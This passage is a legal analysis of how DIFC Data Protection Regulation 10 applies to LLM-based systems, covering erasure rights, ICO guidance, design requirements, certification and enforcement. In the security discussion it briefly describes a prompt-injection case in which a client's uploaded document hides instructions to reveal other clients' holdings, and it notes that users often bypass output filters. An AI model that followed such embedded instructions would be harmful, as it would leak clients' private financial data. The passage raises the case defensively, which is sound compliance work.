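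The EDPB's argument is stronger than Hamburg's for models that memorise personal data. If a prompt can make a model print someone's home address, it is artificial to say the model does not contain that address. Hamburg's position is easier to administer because firms do not have to search billions of parameters for one person's data.

If a model contains personal data, a DIFC firm that downloads it holds data about strangers on its own computers and must respond when they ask for erasure. Regulation 10 does not settle whether a model contains personal data. The resemblance note treats a System as data only where it looks or behaves like someone, and a model that has memorised a client's address does not resemble the client. The note therefore covers accidental resemblance, as in the newsreader example, but not memorisation, which is the more common problem.

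### What a warning excuses

Under the DP Law, people can ask a controller to correct or erase their data (Article 33) and can object to some uses of it (Article 34). Removing one person's influence from a trained model is difficult, which can restrict these rights. In such cases, Article 29(1)(h)(ix) requires the controller to give a clear and explicit warning and to satisfy itself that the person "understands and acknowledges" the restriction, so a sentence deep in a privacy policy would not be enough.

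In return, Article 33(4) excuses a controller that cannot correct or erase data for technical reasons. There are two conditions. The controller must have collected the data from the person concerned, and its warning must have been explicit, clear and prominent, and must have stated that correction or erasure would not be feasible. The excuse covers some requests and not others:

| What the person asks for | Person supplied the data and received the warning | Developer scraped the data |
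|---|---|---|
| A copy of the data | No excuse | No excuse |
| Correction | Excused if technically infeasible | No excuse, on the better reading |
| Erasure, because the purpose has ended | Excused if technically infeasible | No excuse |
| Erasure, after an objection | Excused if technically infeasible | No excuse |
| Erasure, after withdrawing consent | No excuse | No excuse |
| Erasure, because the processing is unlawful | No excuse | No excuse |
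| An end to the processing, after an objection | Controller may continue in the same manner | Controller must stop unless it has compelling grounds |

A warning therefore cannot make unlawful training lawful, and it does little for a firm that relied on consent. Even where the excuse applies, a controller that cannot correct an error must give reasonable help to anyone harmed by it, unless that person supplied the wrong data. For example, if the assistant keeps repeating a false statement about a client, the firm might have to write to the people who saw it.

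The wealth manager's email archive also raises a timing problem, because Article 29 requires the controller to give the warning when it collects the data. Clients who wrote in 2017 received no warning about LLMs, and a warning sent today would probably come too late for those emails. The firm may also struggle to prove that erasure is infeasible, because it could fine-tune the original model again without one client's emails. That often takes little work, whereas the developer of a large model would have to repeat months of training. A firm that keeps the emails in a searchable database and lets the model look them up avoids most of these problems, because it can delete an email from the database.

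People whose data a developer scraped from the web never dealt with the developer, so the first condition fails and no warning can take away their rights. Article 33(1)(c) grants a right to correction "unless it is not technically feasible", but this exception should not be read as a separate excuse. The provision is subject to Article 33(4), whose conditions would be pointless for corrections if a controller could ignore them.

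People whose data was scraped may also never learn that they have a claim. Article 30 requires a controller that gets data from elsewhere to inform the person, usually within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A developer that scraped millions of pages will argue that informing everyone would take disproportionate effort. Someone who never saw a warning has stronger rights on paper than a client who acknowledged one, but the scraping was usually done abroad by a company outside the DP Law's reach. The DIFC firm that uses the model will reply that it does not hold the scraped data, and whether that is correct depends on the unsettled question about weights.

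### Guidance borrowed from the UK

According to the FAQs, where the Commissioner has given no guidance on a topic, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), now the Information Commission, "on most relevant topics would apply". They say this is because the DP Law largely follows the UK's version of the GDPR.

The FAQs also carry a disclaimer that they do not have the force of law and are not legal advice. A firm that follows the ICO has a reasonable argument to make to the Commissioner, but no guaranteed defence. Following the ICO is most useful where the two laws share a rule, as they do on accuracy and legitimate interests. It helps little with the DIFC's own additions, including the warning in Article 29(1)(h)(ix), the exemption for training datasets and the resemblance note.

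The ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (December 2024) treats legitimate interests as the only realistic lawful basis for web scraping. Developers have to prove that they need to scrape when they could, for example, license data from publishers. The ICO also expects them to give people accessible and specific information about the personal data they have collected, and to test whether these measures work. When developers rely on licences and terms of use to control what deployers do, the ICO wants proof that those terms contain effective data protection requirements and that deployers meet them.

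A&O Shearman's *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series* notes that the ICO rejected arguments that AI is exempt from data protection law, that personal data scraped incidentally doesn't count, and that people reasonably expect a practice just because it is common in the industry. The ICO also does not accept that an output filter, which stops a model from displaying certain data, removes the data from the model. A DIFC firm may struggle to argue that a filter at least puts the data "beyond further use" under Article 22, because that provision requires that only the controller and its processors can access the data, and users often find ways around filters.

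The ICO ran a separate consultation on accuracy. Boardman, in *ICO's Third Consultation on Generative AI*, describes it as covering both a model's outputs and the effect of its training data on them. The ICO's position is that the accuracy required depends on the tool's purpose. A tool that people use to make decisions about others has to be much more accurate than one for writing birthday messages, which can invent things. By that standard, the wealth manager should not use a general-purpose assistant for background checks unless somebody verifies the results.

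On 8 October 2026 the ICO, the UK regulator whose guidance the DIFC borrows, reported on its work with ten developers of foundation models, the large models that other AI products build on. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. All ten had changed their practices or promised to. The changes include clearer information, easier routes for anyone who wants to use their data protection rights, and stricter checks on safeguards. The ICO is keeping track of what the developers do. It also acknowledged that current training practices are technically difficult to reconcile with UK data protection law, and it is raising the problem with the government.

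In May 2026 the ICO (2026) was still developing a code of practice on AI, and in October it opened a six-week call for evidence on agents. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The DIFC's drafters took much the same view when they compared a System to an employee. The ten developers' promises to the ICO do not bind them in the DIFC, but a wealth manager that buys from one of them can ask whether its clients in Dubai will get the same means of exercising their rights as people in the UK.

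## What must a firm prove, and when does it need certification?

Regulation 10 sets standards for a System's design and for the notice users see. A firm must be able to prove that its System meets these standards, and for some high-risk uses it also needs a certificate from an outside body.

### Five design requirements

Regulation 10.3.1 of DIFC's 2023 Regulations, the version still in force, applies to any System that may affect people, for better or worse. The design must be:

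- **Ethical:** algorithmic decisions, and the "lineage" of the data behind them (where it came from and what has happened to it since), should be free of bias.
- **Fair:** the System should treat people equally regardless of race, gender and similar factors, and avoid bias or reduce it where possible.
- **Transparent:** people must be able to get an explanation of how the System processes personal data, in non-technical terms and with supporting evidence.
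- **Secure:** the System must keep personal data confidential and prevent breaches that could cause harm.
- **Accountable:** there must be ways to hold someone responsible for the System and its results, such as internal monitoring or regular outside audits.

A firm cannot leave these requirements to its vendor. Regulation 10.3.2(b) prohibits the commercial use of a System whose design does not comply. The guidance notes explain that the requirements are deliberately not limited to developers, because the public deals with Deployers and Operators.

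Accountability is the easiest requirement to meet with an LLM because it depends mostly on the firm. The wealth manager can log every conversation, have an employee review a sample each week and hire an auditor once a year. A firm can also test for fairness without seeing inside the model. For example, a bank could submit the same loan application under a hundred different names and compare the answers. Data lineage is harder. A firm can trace the documents its chatbot looks up, but vendors rarely publish a full list of what they trained the model on.

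An LLM is hard to secure because it receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. A client could upload a document with hidden instructions to reveal other clients' holdings, and the model might follow them. The best protection is software that never gives the model another client's file.

The hardest requirement is the explanation. A firm can easily explain which data it used. For example, its software looked up a year of transactions, sent them to a vendor's model and displayed the summary. Explaining why the model gave one answer and not another is much harder, even for the company that trained it. If the firm asks the model for its reasons, it will get a fluent, non-technical reply, but that reply is poor "supporting evidence" because it may leave out what influenced the answer.

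The clause requires an explanation of how the system processes personal data, not of every calculation. For a chatbot that reports dividends, explaining which records it used is probably enough. A rejected loan applicant will want to know why, so a bank could design its system to use the LLM only to extract income and debts from the applicant's documents, then apply a written formula to make the decision. The bank could then show the applicant the figures and the formula, and the applicant could point out a misread payslip.

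### Evidence on request

Regulation 10.2.2 also requires a Deployer or Operator to supply evidence to people who ask for it:

| Clause (2023 text) | What the firm must supply | Who can ask |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2.2(c) | Evidence that the System meets any audit or certification requirements | Any affected party |
| 10.2.2(d) | Evidence of any algorithm that calls in a human when processing may be unfair or discriminatory, and an assessment of the risk of unjust bias or high-risk processing | Any affected party |
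| 10.2.2(e) | Evidence of an algorithm that calls in a human when authorities need access to personal data to prevent or prosecute crime, and a risk assessment | Any relevant party |
| 10.2.2(f) | Evidence of an algorithm that calls in a human when processing may break Regulation 9, on digital marketing and cookies, and a risk assessment | Any relevant party |
| 10.2.2(g) | A register of how the firm uses its Systems | Any relevant party |
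| 10.2.2(h) | Any other information that demonstrates compliance | The Commissioner |

The Regulations define neither "affected party" nor "relevant party", so both have their natural meaning. A rejected loan applicant is clearly affected. "Relevant" seems broader and could include a corporate client checking on its bank, but it is unclear whether it includes a journalist or a competitor.

It is also unclear whether a System must have an algorithm that calls in a human. Paragraph (d) requires evidence of "any" such algorithm, which could mean "if there is one", while (e) and (f) read as if one exists. Building one is safer even if it is not required, because a firm with nothing to show an applicant who alleges bias is in a weak position.

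For an LLM, the trigger should be in the surrounding software, since the model may fail to detect its own bias. Discrimination also tends to show up across many cases. If a bank's LLM rejected 30% of applicants of one nationality and 15% of equally creditworthy applicants of another, the bank could not see the disparity in any single application. The bank could use a program that compares outcomes every week and alerts a compliance officer when the gap passes a set limit. It could also send every proposed refusal to an employee. Its evidence would be the program, the rule about refusals and the logs.

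The trigger in paragraph (e) matters most for agents. An agent that answers email might receive a police request for a client's records, and the firm should program it to pass the request to a lawyer. Paragraph (f) matters for chatbots because Regulation 9 treats any digital service that uses AI to enable messaging as an electronic communication. If a client has opted out of marketing, the wealth manager's software should stop the chatbot from promoting funds to that client and refer the matter to an employee.

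The register lists each use of a System and why the use is necessary and proportionate. It also covers:

- how people can get access to their information;
- whether the System will only make automated decisions;
- which outside parties receive the data, where they are and on what lawful basis they process it;
- the contractual obligations of any processors.

Small firms could easily miss the duty to keep a register. Regulation 2 exempts firms with fewer than fifty employees from keeping the ordinary record of processing activities unless they do high-risk processing, but Regulation 10 has no such exemption. A ten-person hedge fund that uses an AI drafting assistant may therefore need a register for the assistant but no record of its other processing.

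A Deployer or Operator may redact or summarise the evidence in paragraphs (c) to (f), but not the register. Redactions and summaries are allowed only as far as necessary to protect its intellectual property in the System or in the raw training data, or to comply with legal restrictions on either. The Commissioner can demand the full version and order changes to the redactions. A firm that rents an LLM does not have the full version, because the secrets belong to the vendor, so its contract should require the vendor to send the material directly to the Commissioner when asked.

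### The bar on high-risk use

Regulation 10.3.3 of the 2023 text bans the commercial use or supply of a System for certain high-risk processing, except on these conditions:

- the Commissioner must already have set audit and certification rules for Systems of this kind;
- the System must comply with all of those rules;
- it must process personal data only for purposes that people have defined or approved;
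- the Deployer or Operator must have an Autonomous Systems Officer (ASO) in post.

The text joins these conditions with "and", so a firm must satisfy all four. The guidance notes reserve high-risk processing for Systems that "fully comply" with the certification requirements. Mayer Brown's January 2026 summary omits the condition that the System comply and joins the other three with "or", so a bank that relied on it might wrongly think it could run an uncertified loan screener once it had appointed an ASO.

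The condition about purposes is stricter than the general rule. In high-risk processing, an agent may not set its own purposes, even within limits people have defined, so a person must approve each new purpose.

The bar in Regulation 10.3.3 covers only sub-clause (a) of the DP Law's definition of High Risk Processing Activities, which concerns adopting "new or different technologies or methods". The change must materially increase the risk to people's security or rights, or make it harder for them to exercise their rights. The other sub-clauses cover large amounts of data that are likely to present a high risk, automated evaluation that leads to decisions with legal effects, and material amounts of special category data.

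A System does not need a certificate just because it handles a lot of health data. *DIFC Regulation 10* (Malik, 2026), a guide published by the compliance software company Vanta, takes a cautious approach that goes further than the Regulation's text, treating all four sub-clauses as possible triggers for certification.

The word "different" probably covers a firm that replaces an older method with an LLM, even though LLMs are no longer very new. The Regulations do not define "commercial use" either. A bank's internal tools serve its business, so it would be risky to assume they are exempt.

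**A drafting assistant** probably does not involve high-risk processing if employees check every letter and the vendor deletes the prompts and does not train on them. The technology is different, but the extra risk to clients is small. If the firm fine-tunes the model on ten years of client emails, however, erasing one client's data becomes harder. That makes the processing high-risk under sub-clause (a), even if the risk to clients is no greater.

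**A client chatbot** is harder to judge. The wealth manager should compare it with what clients had before, such as a telephone call with an adviser. A chatbot that can read only the logged-in client's file and cannot place trades may add little risk. A chatbot that can move money, or whose advice many clients would follow without asking an adviser, adds much more risk. The firm should record its reasoning in an impact assessment, because somebody may ask for it under Regulation 10.2.2(d).

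The chatbot's first-use notice could count against the firm. If the wealth manager warns clients that it cannot correct or erase some of their data, it comes close to admitting that the technology makes their rights harder to exercise. The firm should still give the warning, but it should try to design the chatbot so that no warning is needed.

**An LLM that screens loan applicants** almost certainly counts as high-risk processing. One biased pattern could affect thousands of people, and they would struggle to challenge a refusal that nobody can explain. Having an employee approve each refusal reduces the risk, but employees often accept what software recommends. The bank would need an ASO and a certificate for the System. According to DIFC's FAQs, high-risk processing also requires a data protection officer (DPO), who oversees a firm's compliance with the DP Law.

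### Certification, the ASO and the Accelerator

The Commissioner published an accreditation and certification framework in September 2024, a year after Regulation 10 took effect. According to Waystone's *Regulatory Update Middle East, September 2024*, Part 1 explains how organisations apply to become accredited certifiers and how the Commissioner assesses them, and Part 2 explains how accredited certifiers certify Systems for high-risk processing. GCC LexAI's *DIFC Regulation 10*, an AI-generated summary of the framework, lists independence, relevant expertise and open complaints procedures among the requirements for certifiers.

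During that first year, nobody could lawfully use a System commercially for the high-risk processing that Regulation 10.3.3 covers, because there were no requirements to meet. The drafters wrote in their notes that they intended this. Publishing the framework did not immediately solve the problem, because firms also needed a certifier. In an undated guide written before enforcement was due to begin, Waystone still told firms to prepare for certification "once accreditation bodies are established".

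At least one certifier now seems to exist. In September 2026 Malik described Middle East Privacy, a partner of Vanta, as accredited by the DIFC. The Executive Brief's *DIFC starts 30-day AI data rules consultation, with new Regulation 11 underway* reports that the DIFC publishes a list of approved certifiers. Middle East Privacy also supplies outsourced ASOs. It should not certify a System that one of them oversees, so a firm that wants both services would be wise to buy them from different companies.

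The 2024 certification framework covers only high-risk processing, so an ordinary drafting assistant does not seem to need a certificate yet. Regulation 10.3.2(b) also allows the Commissioner to set general requirements for every System. In January 2026, Mayer Brown wrote that it expected certification requirements later that year. It may have been right about the general requirements, but the high-risk framework had already been out for sixteen months.

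There appears to be no public record of a certified generative AI system. The DIFC itself holds a certificate under a different scheme, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management. In November 2026 it announced that it was the first financial centre to achieve the standard, according to Emirates 24|7's *DIFC becomes first financial centre to achieve ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for AI governance* (2026). Malik explains that an ISO 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, while a Regulation 10 certificate covers one particular System.

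The ASO must have much the same skills, status and tasks as a DPO, and Malik says one person can do both jobs. The DIFC has taken a long time to settle the details of the role. Its 2024 submission to the Global Privacy Assembly, *B3. Dubai International Financial Centre*, described a plan for an advisory committee to help write the officer's "job description". Waystone's guide later reported a public survey on what the ASO should do. The DIFC was still clarifying the role in June 2026.

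Firms can test a System before they apply for a certificate. The DIFC was considering a sandbox in 2023 and has since launched one, the Regulation 10 Accelerator, without much publicity. According to Waystone, firms that are building, buying or already using AI can have a System checked against Regulation 10 and the principles of privacy by design. GCC LexAI's *DIFC Regulation 10 Accelerator Framework*, also AI-generated, says that companies outside the DIFC can apply, and that applicants supply a design document and a demonstration and sign a confidentiality agreement if asked. The wealth manager could describe the software and instructions around its chatbot but would need the vendor's help to describe the model.

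### Enforcement, fines and private claims

Regulation 10 has been binding since 1 September 2023 and has no transition period. Waystone's guide says the DIFC planned to begin enforcement "early in 2026". Malik dates full enforcement to January 2026, and Noqta's *Dubai's DIFC Tightens AI Data Rules as Regulation 10 Enters Full Enforcement* (2026) gives the date as 1 January. Neither cites a notice from the Commissioner, and there does not appear to be a public one, so January 2026 is plausible but unconfirmed. Delaying enforcement would not make earlier breaches lawful.

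The Commissioner can issue directions and impose fines. Schedule 2 of the DP Law sets fines for particular breaches, and Article 62(3) allows fines for any other breach. Noqta, a consultancy, puts fines since the July 2025 amendments at roughly $25,000 to $50,000 per violation, with no stated cap for repeated or flagrant breaches, but it does not identify the provision behind these figures.

Under Regulation 7, the Commissioner must first give the firm written notice of the alleged breach and the amount of the fine. If the firm objects, the Commissioner cannot collect the fine until the objection is resolved. The firm has thirty days from the Commissioner's final decision to go to the DIFC Courts. A firm that falsely advertises a certificate risks a separate investigation for deceptive practices under Regulation 6.2.

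People can also sue under the private right of action that Law No. 1 of 2025 added in July 2025. KPMG's *Strengthening data privacy and protection in DIFC* cites the law correctly, but the official Dubai Media Office announcement misdates it to 2005. Bird & Bird's *DIFC enacts amendments to Data Protection Law* advises firms to review their complaints procedures and to keep impact assessments for high-risk processing in a "defensible compliance file".

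The duty to supply evidence makes such claims easier to bring. A rejected applicant can ask for the bank's assessment of bias before deciding whether to sue, and does not have to wait for the Commissioner to act. The bank is also easier to hold liable than its vendor. According to the DIFC's FAQs, a controller is liable for damage from unlawful processing, but a processor is liable only if it broke a duty that applies specifically to processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions.

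There is little evidence of how these requirements work in practice. Mayer Brown, Malik and Noqta all wrote about Regulation 10 in 2026, and none mentions a fine or court decision under it. There may still have been some, because the Commissioner's standard notice makes publication optional.

### The June 2026 proposals

The DIFC Authority proposed changes to Regulation 10 in June 2026, in Consultation Paper No. 3, and comments closed on 18 July. Noqta wrote in August that the proposals were moving towards enactment, but the DIFC does not appear to have announced a final text by early December, so the 2023 version still applies.

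Mid-East.Info's *DIFC Announces Consultation of amended DIFC Data Protection Regulations* (2026), which reproduces the official press release, puts safety first among the aims. Hadef & Partners (2026) explain that the proposed Regulation 10.3.1 would add safety to the five existing design requirements. Firms would need safeguards to identify how a System uses data, assess risks of harm, including physical harm, and reduce discriminatory results. A wealth manager, for example, might need to plan how its chatbot responds when a client who has lost a lot of money mentions suicide.

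Under the proposed guidance on Regulation 10.2.2(a), a bank's talking kiosk could not give the first-use notice simply by referring customers to a website. The proposed Regulation 10.2.2(b)(vi) would let a firm describe its own privacy measures in place of a finished code. In return, the Commissioner could request an impact assessment or convene a body to review and audit the System.

The proposed Regulation 10.3.3 would require an ASO to have regulatory, technical and organisational expertise beyond that of a DPO. Hadef & Partners warn firms not to assume that their existing DPO will qualify. A lawyer who knows the DP Law well may not know how to test an LLM for bias, for example. The proposed Regulation 10.3.4 would require firms without an ASO to still make someone responsible for compliance. In the 2023 text, Regulation 10.3.4 is the clause that treats Deployers as controllers, so citations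 need to specify the version.

A new Regulation 11 would let the Commissioner recognise other accreditation and certification schemes. Hadef & Partners expect this to spare some firms a completely separate DIFC process for a System that already has a robust certificate. ISO 42001 is an obvious candidate but not a direct substitute, because evidence that a vendor manages AI responsibly doesn't establish that a bank's loan screener treats applicants fairly.
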